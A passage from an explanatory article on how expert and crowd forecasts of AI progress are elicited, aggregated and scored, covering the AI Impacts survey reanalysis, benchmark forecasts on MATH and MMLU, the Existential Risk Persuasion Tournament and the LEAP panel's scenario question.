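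| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, Gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, Gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's curve reaches 80% earlier than either the task curve or the occupation curve. No average of those two curves could do that, so the early date comes from his use of the median. In the table, the task curve is just under 80% in 2103 and the occupation curve is just under 50%, so their average is roughly 64%. In 2048 they average roughly 35%. If he had merged the wordings but kept the mean, he would have reported about a 35% chance by 2048 and a 64% chance by 2103, instead of 20% and 80%.

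He rates his confidence that the median improves on the mean as "very low" and says he chose the median only for convenience. He has high confidence in the flexible curves, but they change almost nothing. He is moderately confident about merging the two wordings.

Another candidate was the geometric mean of odds, which many forecasting researchers recommend because it gives more weight to forecasts near 0% or 100%. If one forecast is 10% and the other drops from 1% to 0.1%, the ordinary mean only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. But a single forecast of 0% or 100% forces the combined forecast to the same value, and the calculation is undefined if both occur. Adamczewski avoided this by raising the lowest probabilities and lowering the highest to chosen limits. With limits of about 10% and 90%, the result resembled the ordinary mean.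 Using the ordinary mean therefore amounts to distrusting every forecast outside that range, which he finds odd in a survey that asks people for their 10% and 90% points.

Adamczewski is surest of his decision to show how much the respondents disagree. Earlier charts drew a 95% confidence interval around the mean curve. The interval was narrow because the sample was large, and a casual reader could mistake it for the range of expert opinion. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover nearly the whole chart, so he shades the middle half. That half runs from a 1% chance to a 60% chance in 2048, and from 25% to 100% in 2103. He admits that part of this width comes from the question formats and wordings, since the band pools people who answered different forms. He says a purist might conclude that expert opinion here is undefined or unstable.

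### Zeros, certainties and half a million years

Some respondents gave probabilities of 0% or 100%, which a Gamma curve can't represent because it is above 0% and below 100% at every future date. On the occupation question, the median probability within 10 years was exactly 0%, and at least 15% of people still gave 0% within 50 years. More than a quarter of fixed-years respondents gave a 100% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2073. Fitting a Gamma curve makes these answers less extreme. That may be what the respondents meant, since people often write 0% for "very unlikely".

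The fixed-probabilities framing has a different problem. Respondents could type any number of years, so a few huge answers can make the mean absurdly large. For the task milestone, the mean 90% point was about 457,000 years away, against a median of 50 years. For occupations, the mean was about 508,000 years for the 10% point and just over a million for the 90% point. Roughly 390 people answered the occupation question in this format, so one person typing 200 million years would raise the mean by more than 500,000 years. Some respondents may have typed huge numbers to mean "never", because the field accepted only numbers.

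Asking about fixed years avoids such figures by cutting off the tail. The average fixed-years respondent gave occupations a 24.7% chance within 50 years, leaving about three quarters of the probability beyond the last horizon on the form. The published 50% date, 2116, is 93 years after the survey. For this half of the sample, all probabilities past year 50 come from the shape of the curve.

The shape of the fitted curve can matter a lot. Take a respondent who gives the median answers of 0%, 2% and 10% at 10, 20 and 50 years. A Gamma curve through the last two points gives 0.5% at 10 years, close enough to the 0% answer, and reaches 50% after about 160 years. A Weibull curve fits equally well and reaches 50% after 142 years, while a lognormal curve reaches it after 229. The respondent's answers don't favour any of the three, so this person's median date depends on which curve the analyst chooses.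 The three curves give similar probabilities for 2116 (26%, 28% and 22%), which is another reason why the choice of curve hardly shifts an average of probabilities.

Extrapolation also affects the near end. The task forecast gives a 10% chance by 2027, four years after the survey, but the fixed-years form asked about nothing sooner than 10 years. For the half of the sample given that form, the 2027 figure depends on the shape of the Gamma curve before the earliest year they were asked about. The fixed-probabilities half were asked when the chance would reach 10%, and their median answer was 5 years.

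### An earlier survey with a "never" box

Müller and Bostrom ran an influential earlier survey in 2012 and 2013, published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They invited four groups, including the 100 most-cited authors in AI, and got 170 responses. They also used the term "high-level machine intelligence", but defined it as a machine that matches or beats a typical person in most professions. They fixed the probabilities at 10%, 50% and 90% for everyone. For each probability, respondents chose a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked a box marked "never".

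| Probability | Median year | Mean year | Respondents who ticked "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 2 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 7 |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 28 |

Respondents could not enter a year after 5000, which kept the means within a century or so of the medians. The limit is arbitrary, so the weight it gives to the most sceptical respondents is arbitrary too. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their means, which matters most at 90%, where one respondent in six answered "never". If they also left those answers out of the medians, 2075 is the median for the 142 people who gave a year. The median for all 170 would be the 85th-earliest answer, which is the 60% quantile of the dates given.

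Unlike a number field, the box separates people who expect a very long wait from people who expect no arrival at all. Both groups were large in an earlier poll. Müller and Bostrom report that at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, the organisers asked when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, with ordered bins for the answers. Of 123 answers, 41% were "more than 50 years" and 41% were "never". A single bin for "more than 50 years or never" would have held about four fifths of the answers.

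Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, so the comparable group in 2023 is the half of AI Impacts respondents who were also asked for years. Their median was 20 years, or 2043, down from a wait of about 27 years in Müller and Bostrom's survey a decade earlier. The headline dates, 2040 from Müller and Bostrom and 2047 from AI Impacts, instead suggest that experts came to expect the date seven years later. Even the like-for-like comparison is loose, because the two surveys had different respondents and AI Impacts asked about machines that do every task, a higher bar than machines that do most professions.

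### How the headline travelled

To see which dates from the 2023 survey other authors repeat, Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint. Seven gave a date for either milestone. Six of those gave only the task date, and one gave both. The sample is small, but the pattern fits VentureBeat's coverage, which ran under a headline about a 50% chance that AI beats humans at all tasks in 20 years.

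AI Impacts has itself sometimes led with the task date. In *2022 AI expert survey results*, its announcement of the previous round, it reported 37 years until a 50% chance of the task milestone and acknowledged that it had "biasedly" left out the occupation question, which had produced much later dates in 2016. The abstract of the 2023 paper gives both dates, with the task date first.

Quoting both estimates doesn't prevent misreading them. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report for policymakers, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, and say that the occupation estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Some respondents may have made the same mistake, which is one of Grace and colleagues' explanations for the gap.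 The RAND report also says that framing within one definition can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, slightly less than the 17 years between the two formats in 2023.

Adamczewski would prefer that people not quote a single year. His shortest recommended summary is that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. This conveys the uncertainty better than "2047" does, although both dates depend on using the median, the choice he is least confident in. AI Impacts welcomed his work in its *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and Adamczewski says the group plans to use his code for future rounds. The code lets anyone switch between the mean and the median and see how far the dates move.

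## AI benchmark results that fell in forecasters' tails

Nobody can yet check the AI Impacts dates, but forecasts about benchmarks can be checked within a few years, and some early ones missed badly. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on four benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score any AI system would have reached on each benchmark by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

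| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | classifying images that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

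The MATH and MMLU results both lay above the crowd's 90% range, and so above its 95% quantile. For a well-calibrated crowd, about one result in twenty should lie above that quantile.

### What the Hypermind form allowed

The scale did not exclude any possible result, since a benchmark score can't exceed 100%. But Hypermind's interface restricted the distributions forecasters could enter, and on some questions it capped the standard deviation. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who published his entries, wrote in his notes on MMLU, "Why is the max SD so low???" He later estimated a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% range if he had been free to widen it.

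Lifland had not reached the cap in his MATH forecast. He would probably have given high scores more weight if he could have combined several curves, as Metaculus allows, but he was 90% sure that the actual score of 50.3% would still have been above his 95% quantile. By his own account, then, the form may explain his miss on MMLU but explains little of his miss on MATH.

Steinhardt got better evidence on MATH from Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record, which he paid about $2,500 to forecast the best score in 2026. They had more money at stake than Hypermind's forecasters, whose prizes came to about $20 per person for each question, and the software they used accepted any distribution, so it did not cap their uncertainty. In June 2022 a system reached 50.3%, which was around the 75% quantile of their forecast for 2026. They had therefore given only about a 25% chance that the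 best score in 2026 would be higher than that.

Hypermind also displayed the current score, which for MATH was 6.9%. One participant suspected that this pulled uninformed forecasters' estimates down. In the hotel-price experiment, a printed number both shifted and narrowed people's distributions. The displayed score could have had the same effects here, but nobody tested this.

Luck also played a part. The 50.3% came from Google's Minerva model, whose paper appeared on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if the paper had appeared a day later, the crowd's 12.7% would have looked too optimistic.

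### One forecast with two tails

Suppose that in 2021 Ines shared the crowd's median forecast for MATH. On a quantile form, she gave 7, 10, 12.7, 17 and 25 as her 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles. (Only the median comes from Hypermind; the other four numbers are invented.) Her form leaves 5% of the probability above 25, and an analyst who wants a complete curve has to decide how to distribute it.

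One analyst spreads the 5% evenly between 25 and 100. Another uses the upper tail of a bell curve with Ines's median and 95% quantile. Both draw straight lines between her other answers, starting from the old record of 6.9. The table shows both curves' scores for the result of 50.3. The log score is relative to a flat curve from 0 to 100, as on Metaculus, and the CRPS is in percentage points.

| Tail above 25 | Log score (higher is better) | CRPS (lower is better) | Average loss over the five quantiles (lower is better) |
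|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | −2.7 | 31.2 | 16.0 |
| Bell curve | −11.0 | 33.0 | 16.0 |

The log score depends only on the density at the outcome, 50.3, where the bell curve's density is about 3,900 times lower than the even spread's. Metaculus's floor would have limited the score to −4.6, but Ines would still be almost two points worse off because of a decision she did not make.

The analyst's choice of tail can't change the CRPS much, because both curves put between 95% and 100% of their probability below every score from 25 to 50.3. The squared gap at each of those scores is therefore between 0.90 and 1, so over those 25.3 points the two results can differ by at most 2.5. The quantile loss doesn't change at all, because it uses only the five numbers Ines wrote down.

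That stability has a drawback. Suppose Ines had thought hard about a sudden jump and put her last 5% between 45 and 55. Her log score would have been −0.7, much better than for either curve in the table. Her CRPS would have been 30.9, barely better than the even spread's 31.2, and her five quantiles would have been the same, because a quantile form that stops at 95% doesn't record how the last 5% is spread.

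All three CRPS figures come mostly from the distance between 50.3 and the bulk of her forecast. If Minerva had come out a day later, the even-spread version would have had a CRPS of about 4.

### The second year

By 30 June 2023, the record was 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, the latter set by GPT-4. Steinhardt had registered forecasts in July 2022, and the results fell at his 41% quantile for MATH and his 66% quantile for MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than Steinhardt.

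Hypermind's crowd had an extra month and did worse. Its distribution for MATH was narrow and contained the result, but the MMLU result again lay far outside. While the question was open, Steinhardt publicly noted that the crowd's median for MMLU, 72.5%, looked too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models would give 74.2%. A cap on the spread can make a forecast too narrow, but it doesn't explain a median below what existing methods could already achieve. The miss seems to reflect a mistaken belief, or perhaps old forecasts that nobody had updated.

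Sarma and colleagues, in the RAND report, cite Steinhardt's experiment as finding that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, and say that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year. The first year does not fully support this account, because no group of researchers registered forecasts in 2021. Steinhardt inferred that they would have done worse than Hypermind, based on his own expectations and on informal conversations, including one person's remark that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. The researchers he assessed in 2023 wrote down numbers, with some money at stake. He thought this extra effort and the kind of expert who volunteers to forecast explained part of the change.

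The rules on which scores counted also affected the results. The paper that reported 69.6% on MATH included another method that scored about ten points higher, but it had trained on data that the question did not allow. Weeks later a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3%, but the benchmark's rules excluded calculators and scripts, as one of its creators explained. A forecaster who was right about what AI could do could still miss by ten points or more by misjudging which scores would count.

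### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The larger test of expert forecasts ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some superforecasters and the others specialists in subjects such as AI, biosecurity and climate. They answered 172 forecasting questions, debated with one another and revised their answers. Participants could win prizes for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

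For MATH and MMLU, participants forecast quantiles for the best score in 2024 and in 2030. The highest quantile in the published comparisons is 95%. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95% quantile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, and the record passed that within a year. Minerva came out at about the time of the first stage, and many superforecasters seem not to have taken it into account. The experts' first answers were much higher, possibly because they had heard about Minerva in time. By the final stage, the superforecasters had raised their numbers, and at least one participant was citing the Hypermind results as a warning against underestimating progress.

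The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* summarises the results and gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened on four AI questions. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts. The olympiad question asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

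| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These are presumably the probabilities of a result at least as good as the actual one. The summary doesn't explain how they were calculated from the participants' answers. But assumptions about the tails can shift each person's figure by at most five percentage points, because a result beyond someone's 95% quantile has a probability between 0% and 5%. Such shifts are too small to explain the whole gap between the superforecasters' 7.2% on MMLU and the experts' 25%.

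The olympiad figure is less robust because it comes from the early end of a distribution over dates. If the lowest quantile on the form was 5%, the superforecasters' 2.3% depends largely on the curve the analyst drew for dates before that quantile. Under the log score, the penalty is 3.8 for a forecast of 2.3% and would be 5.3 for 0.5%. With either probability, the superforecasters thought a gold medal by 2025 was very unlikely.

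The experts did better than a general verdict of "underestimated" suggests. A result to which they gave 43.5% is close to their median, and one to which they gave 25% is an ordinary result in the upper quarter of their forecast. For calibrated forecasters, the probabilities in such a table should average about 50%. If the four questions were independent, calibrated forecasters would average as low as the experts about 4% of the time, and as low as the superforecasters about 0.1% of the time. But the questions were far from independent, because better language models pushed up all four results. The table therefore contains perhaps one or two separate surprises, which makes the superforecasters' record poor and the experts' only mildly so.

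In August 2023, Steinhardt compared the tournament's forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus, which gave a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU record would exceed the superforecasters' 95% quantile. Based on the Institute's figures, the record seems to have fallen just short of that quantile, so the superforecasters did better than Steinhardt had expected.

Across all 38 tournament questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and neither group's typical member beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both fields, which helped them on hydrogen and hurt them on AI.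 The experts' better results on AI benchmarks may therefore come partly from a general tendency to expect fast change in their own fields, rather than from a better sense of the tails.

### Where the benchmarks stand

In 2021, Hypermind's crowd predicted a top score of 52% on the MATH benchmark for June 2025, with a range of roughly 40% to 60%, and Steinhardt found that forecast surprisingly high. By 2025 the best reported score on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset, was above 97%. MATH no longer distinguishes the leading models.

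On Metaculus, the crowd overestimated the top score on QuALITY. The user elifland posted *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* in February 2022, to resolve at the start of 2025. The crowd forecast 80.6 and the result was 69.7. The scoring method and the subset of questions may differ from the tournament's, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show how much a finding that forecasters underestimated AI can depend on the version of the benchmark used. Published records can also lag behind what models can do. Steinhardt noted in 2023 that several known techniques would probably have raised the MMLU score, but nobody had formally published a result using them.

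Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits predictions its author made in mid-January. By early March, the forecast for the longest software task AI could complete with a 50% success rate was already clearly too low.

### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The benchmark forecasters gave low probabilities to results that then occurred, and anyone could check their forecasts against those results. The same tournament asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100, a forecast that can't yet be checked. The median was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. The Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median was 5%.

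It then asked the same sample in another way. Respondents saw ten examples of probabilities as odds, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning in one's lifetime and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. They filled in X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction.

| Event by 2100 | Asked as a percentage | Asked as odds, beside examples |
|---|---|---|
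| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The figures in the first row differ by a factor of 750,000. Taken literally, the median answer in odds implies that human extinction is less likely than a given baby becoming president.

The questions differed in both their unit and their examples, and the design doesn't separate the two effects. People mostly see percentages used for fairly likely events, such as election results, and odds used for lotteries and lightning, so the unit alone could suggest how large a probability to give. The examples could also have acted as anchors, since both medians in odds lie just beyond the presidential example of 1 in 10 million. A further survey could separate the effects by showing some people the rare examples as percentages and others odds beside common events, such as rolling a five.

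It is also unclear which answer is closer to what the respondents believe. Someone who types 5% may mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", and so may someone who types 15 million. On a percentage form, 1 in 15 million is 0.0000067%, a number few people would think to enter. Metaculus would not accept it, because its yes-or-no forecasts can't go below 0.1%.

An Institute staff member, replying in a personal capacity to a reader who raised the result, said the size of the effect had surprised the team, which had thought a lot about framing when designing the tournament but not about this kind. The staff member expected the tournament's participants to be less affected than the public, because most experts had already formed views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities.

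That is plausible, but experts could be "less affected" and still be affected a lot. If switching to odds lowered their answers by a factor of only 1,000, their 6% would become about 1 in 17,000. Nobody asked the tournament's participants the odds version, so we don't know how much their published medians depend on the percentage format.

Scoring can't settle whether 5% or 1 in 15 million is the better forecast of human extinction by 2100. If humanity survives, the 5% forecast gets a log score of −0.05 and the 1 in 15 million forecast gets practically zero. If it doesn't, the scores are −3.0 and −16.5, but nobody will be left to compare them. Questions about rare events that humanity would survive would help, because organisers could ask many of them. If people gave 5% to each of 59 independent events and none happened, that outcome would have had less than a 5% chance according to their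 forecasts. But no feasible number of questions would distinguish 1 in a million from 1 in 15 million.

The employee also said that forecasters' handling of low probabilities had been studied very little and that the Forecasting Research Institute had begun a project on it. The Institute's 2025 summary of the tournament still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts among its future work. Its later panel of AI experts also includes experiments on question framing.

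## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's three-scenario question

After its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers questions about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel and its first three surveys. The panel had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The Institute sought experts policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and think tank researchers. It plans to survey the panel for at least three years and repeat some questions to see how each person's answers change.

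Few of the experts on the Institute's lists took part. Of 1,640 industry professionals, for example, 57 had completed at least one survey. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the people they had set out to reach, and their main findings stayed the same. But weights can correct only for characteristics the researchers know, such as profession, and not for a greater interest in AI among those who took part.

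Panelists answer yes-or-no questions with a probability. For most quantities and dates they give quantiles, usually the 25%, 50% and 75% ones, and for some they give only a single best estimate. The form also includes background information and recent figures. For the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI, it gave 2% for late 2024, a figure from an early version of a study. The researchers later published a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030, which is nine times the figure on the form but only a little more than four times the revised one. Nobody knows what the experts would have forecast if they had seen 4.1%.

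The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and part of their pay depends on accuracy under proper scoring rules. Every question therefore needs an answer that somebody can establish later, which led to an unusual question about the general pace of AI progress.

### Three descriptions of 2030

In the first survey, held in the summer of 2025, panelists read several pages describing three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used the same scenarios in a later survey and summarised them in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The table gives part of their summary.

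| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | AI does years of research in months or days |
| Freelance software | AI can do half of the jobs that take an experienced person a day | AI can do almost all jobs that take five days | AI surpasses every freelance engineer |
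| Robots | They can unload dishwashers in some homes | They do the dishes as fast as people | They can help in any home or factory |

An ability counts only if some AI system has it, is about as reliable as a professional, and costs no more than the professional's pay. The system doesn't have to be in use, because the scenarios are about capabilities, not adoption.

Panelists then predicted what percentage of the panel, asked at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The experts' average forecasts were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. Murphy and colleagues reported averages here because each person's three answers add up to 100%, so the averages do too, while the medians may not.

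The scenarios are ordered categories, but unlike bins on a number line they have no edges. Each describes a single state of the world, and the "best match" wording makes it a category containing every future closer to it than to the other two. The slow category therefore includes all futures in which AI improves less than the slow scenario describes, and the rapid category includes all those in which AI improves more than the rapid scenario describes.

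A future can also fit several scenarios at once. By 2030, AI might match the moderate scenario in software while robots still fall short of the slow one. Panelists were warned of this in the instructions and asked to judge AI progress as a whole, so two people who agree on every fact in 2030 could still vote for different scenarios.

### Nothing below "slow"

Soon after the report came out in November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that the slow scenario was far too ambitious to be the lowest option. In that scenario, AI can write respectable short stories, match a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks of up to an hour, and produce a three-minute song that listeners rate as highly as one from a major label. Bouchard puts the chance of all this by the end of 2030 at well below one in 1,000. Forecasters who agree still have to divide 100% among three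 scenarios that all seem too optimistic to them.

Bouchard's best evidence is about household robots. In the slow scenario, they can make coffee and load a dishwasher, but they work in only some homes, more slowly than people and with occasional help. The median Metaculus forecast for a "reliable and general household robot" was mid-2032, and Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism about robots, expected a general-purpose household humanoid to take about another decade. Both forecasts are for more capable robots than the ones in the scenario.

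The objection is weaker for software. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) cites a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI on software tasks and measures their length by the time a human expert would need. In May 2026 METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about three hours. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, but a model at that level may well complete half of all eight-hour tasks, which is roughly what the slow scenario requires for freelance software work.

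A co-author replied on the forum, speaking personally. The co-author said that respondents only had to choose the best match, and trusted them to see that "slow" also covered anything slower. More scenarios, the co-author argued, would have made the survey longer and the answers less careful. The team had tried a version with a section on current capabilities, which also added to the burden. Some respondents had the opposite complaint to Bouchard's, that the slow scenario had already happened. The co-author accepted that the report should have said "best matching" when it gave the results, and promised to add it.

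The first of these points answers the charge that sceptics had nowhere to put their probability, since they could put it all on "slow". But readers then can't tell how much of the 28% came from people who expected AI to stall and how much from people who expected the "slow" description to come true. The descriptions could also have shifted people's views. When Becker and colleagues moved the bins of an inflation question, respondents' forecasts moved too. A panelist might likewise take the lowest scenario as the least that informed people expect.

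A fourth scenario, such as "little change since 2025", would have separated the two groups of pessimists. But because of partition dependence, even people who thought it absurd would probably have given it some probability. The Institute could measure this effect by giving the fourth scenario to a random half of the panel.

### Shares of votes reported as probabilities

The other dispute was about what the 23% meant. Respondents had predicted a share of votes, but Murphy and colleagues first wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a world that most closely mirrored the rapid scenario, and a 28% chance of the slow one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a post that announced the panel, also gave the 23% as a chance. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote does not think the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

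Two imaginary panelists, Greta and Hugo, illustrate the problem. Greta thinks there is a 23% chance that AI will match the rapid scenario. If it does, she expects the evidence to be so clear that every panelist will choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects nobody to. Hugo is certain that progress will be moderate, but he expects 23% of panelists to call it rapid anyway because experts often disagree. Both therefore answer 23%. If asked for their own probabilities of rapid progress, Greta would have said 23% and Hugo zero.

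Greta's answer follows from the scoring rule, which uses squared error. If S is the share of panelists who will choose "rapid" and r is the forecaster's answer, the expected penalty is

E(S − r)² = Var(S) + (E(S) − r)²

The forecaster can't change the variance of S, so the best answer is the expected share. If p is the probability of rapid progress, a is the share who would choose "rapid" in that case, and b is the share who would choose it otherwise, then

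E(S) = p × a + (1 − p) × b

This is also the probability that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid". The published 23% is therefore a probability, but it equals p only if the panel is always right, as in Greta's forecast, or if the errors in the two directions cancel out.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, gives an example with a panel of 57. A forecaster believes that there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, that 49 panelists will say "rapid" if it happens, and that 11 will say so if it doesn't. (The text has 13 in one place, but the results need 11.) The expected share is 35%, well above the forecaster's own 23%. Had the Institute scored by absolute error, the best answer would have been the median of the forecaster's distribution, which is 20%, because the lower share has a 77% chance of being right.

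A footnote in the original report added to the confusion by describing the question as being about the probability that panelists would choose each scenario. titotal reads this as the chance that "rapid" will be the most common answer, which gives yet another number. Suppose the forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks "rapid" has a 90% chance of being the most common answer if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. The probability that "rapid" is the most common answer is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

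Respondents could have mixed up these questions, as the team did. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took the survey, said on the forum that he had misread it. The published average therefore probably combines vote shares with personal probabilities, in unknown proportions.

By early December 2025 the team had corrected both the report and the launch post to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will call the state of AI rapid. The new wording matches the question, but the probabilities of respondents who answered a different question can't be recovered from it.

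The team also defended the design in its exchange with titotal, arguing that a forecast of "rapid progress" can be scored only if someone decides in 2030 whether it happened, and that a vote settles this. Ezra Karger, the report's corresponding author, added that the question separates a person's own opinion from the panel's, so someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict what the others will say. Another forum user pointed out that researchers often ask people how others will answer to get around respondents' wish to look good. titotal accepted that scoring matters but doubted that one number could separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel.

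titotal's remedy is to ask for the person's own probability as well, along with questions that can be scored, such as how many panelists would agree if progress really were rapid. Two extra numbers would be enough to check one answer against another. The formula above can be turned round to give

p = (E(S) − b) / (a − b)

For the forecaster in titotal's example, this fraction is (35 − 20) / (86 − 20), or 23%. For Hugo, a and b are both 23%, so the fraction is undefined (0/0), and his vote share contains no information about his probability of rapid progress.

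Squared error also ignores the order of the scenarios. Suppose that in 2030 the panel votes 80% slow, 20% moderate and 0% rapid. One forecaster predicted 50%, 50% and 0%, and another predicted 50%, 20% and 30%. Both have a total squared error of 0.18, although the second expected 30% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario and nobody did. The ranked probability score, calculated with the actual cumulative shares instead of the usual zeros and ones, is 0.09 for the first and 0.18 for the second.

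Karger told titotal that the mistake had no large effect on the report, which had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that the rest of the report stood. Still, the "23% chance" was the sort of figure readers remember, and only a handful of the report's 18 questions were about AI progress in general.

### From quartiles to a pooled curve

For the panel's other questions, Murphy and colleagues publish "pooled distributions", which combine each expert's uncertainty with the disagreement among experts. An analyst builds such a curve by fitting a distribution to each expert's quantiles and then averaging the distributions, as AI Impacts did with its three points.

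With quartiles, half of each person's probability lies outside the two outer answers. The five quantiles in Zhu and colleagues' experiment left only a tenth outside. Suppose Lena, an imaginary panelist, forecasts the world's private investment in AI in 2030 with quartiles of $200 billion, $260 billion and $338 billion. The median is the real median expert's forecast, and the other two figures are invented. Each quartile is 1.3 times the one before, so many curves that are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale pass through all three. The table shows the probability of very high investment under three of these curves.

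| Curve, on a logarithmic scale | More than $500 billion | More than $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve (normal) | 4.6% | 0.03% |
| Logistic | 6.1% | 0.35% |
| Laplace, with a sharp peak and heavier tails | 8.9% | 1.4% |

The curves differ by a factor of two at $500 billion and by a factor of about 50 at $1 trillion, and Lena wrote nothing that would justify choosing one over another. Averaging the curves of 300 experts would not remove the problem, because the analyst uses the same shape for every expert.

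Murphy and colleagues also found that, across all the questions on which panelists could express uncertainty, 49% of the total variation came from individuals' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. This split uses the standard identity that the variance of the pooled distribution equals the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means.

If two experts have medians of 20 and 40, and each one's 25th and 75th percentiles lie 6.7 points from the median, the variance of their means, which measures their disagreement, is 100. If the analyst fits normal curves, each expert's own variance is about 99, so individual uncertainty and disagreement each account for about half of the total. With the same answers, individual uncertainty rises to 55% of the total if the analyst fits logistic curves, and to 65% with Laplace curves. So "about half each" is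 a reasonable summary of the panel, but I would not rely on the difference between 49% and 51%, or even on which part is larger.

The experts' disagreement is easy to see without a curve. A quarter of them gave more than an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave less than 30%. The Millennium problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, and mathematicians had solved one of them by 2025. If the question resolves as yes, an expert who said 30% gets a log score of −1.20, and one who said 81% gets −0.21.

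Readers can also mistake a share of experts for a probability on the quantile questions. Murphy and colleagues report that 23% of experts expect AI to saturate FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. This is the share whose median forecast is a score of 90% or more. An expert whose median is 85% is not counted, but may think a score of 90% quite likely.

Karger and colleagues asked for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles on their main economic questions, so the results depend less on the fitted curve. They combined the answers both by taking medians and by pooling the distributions. For US economic growth in the years to 2030 if AI progress is rapid, the median economist's 10% and 90% quantiles were 1.2% and 5.5% a year. In the pooled distribution, the 10% quantile was the same but the 90% quantile was 6.4%, because pooling keeps the forecasts of the few economists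 who expect a boom, which medians leave out.

The pooled tails still depended on a cap of 10% annual growth, which Karger and colleagues set so that a few extreme forecasts would not dominate the variance. Some AI experts expected much faster growth, and the 90% quantile of their group's pooled distribution ended up at the cap, which hid how much faster. At the other extreme, one superforecaster entered −100% as the 10% quantile of growth to represent human extinction. A smooth curve from this answer to a median of ordinary growth gives a lot of probability to a catastrophic but survivable collapse, which the forecaster may have thought very unlikely.

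### The panel's second year

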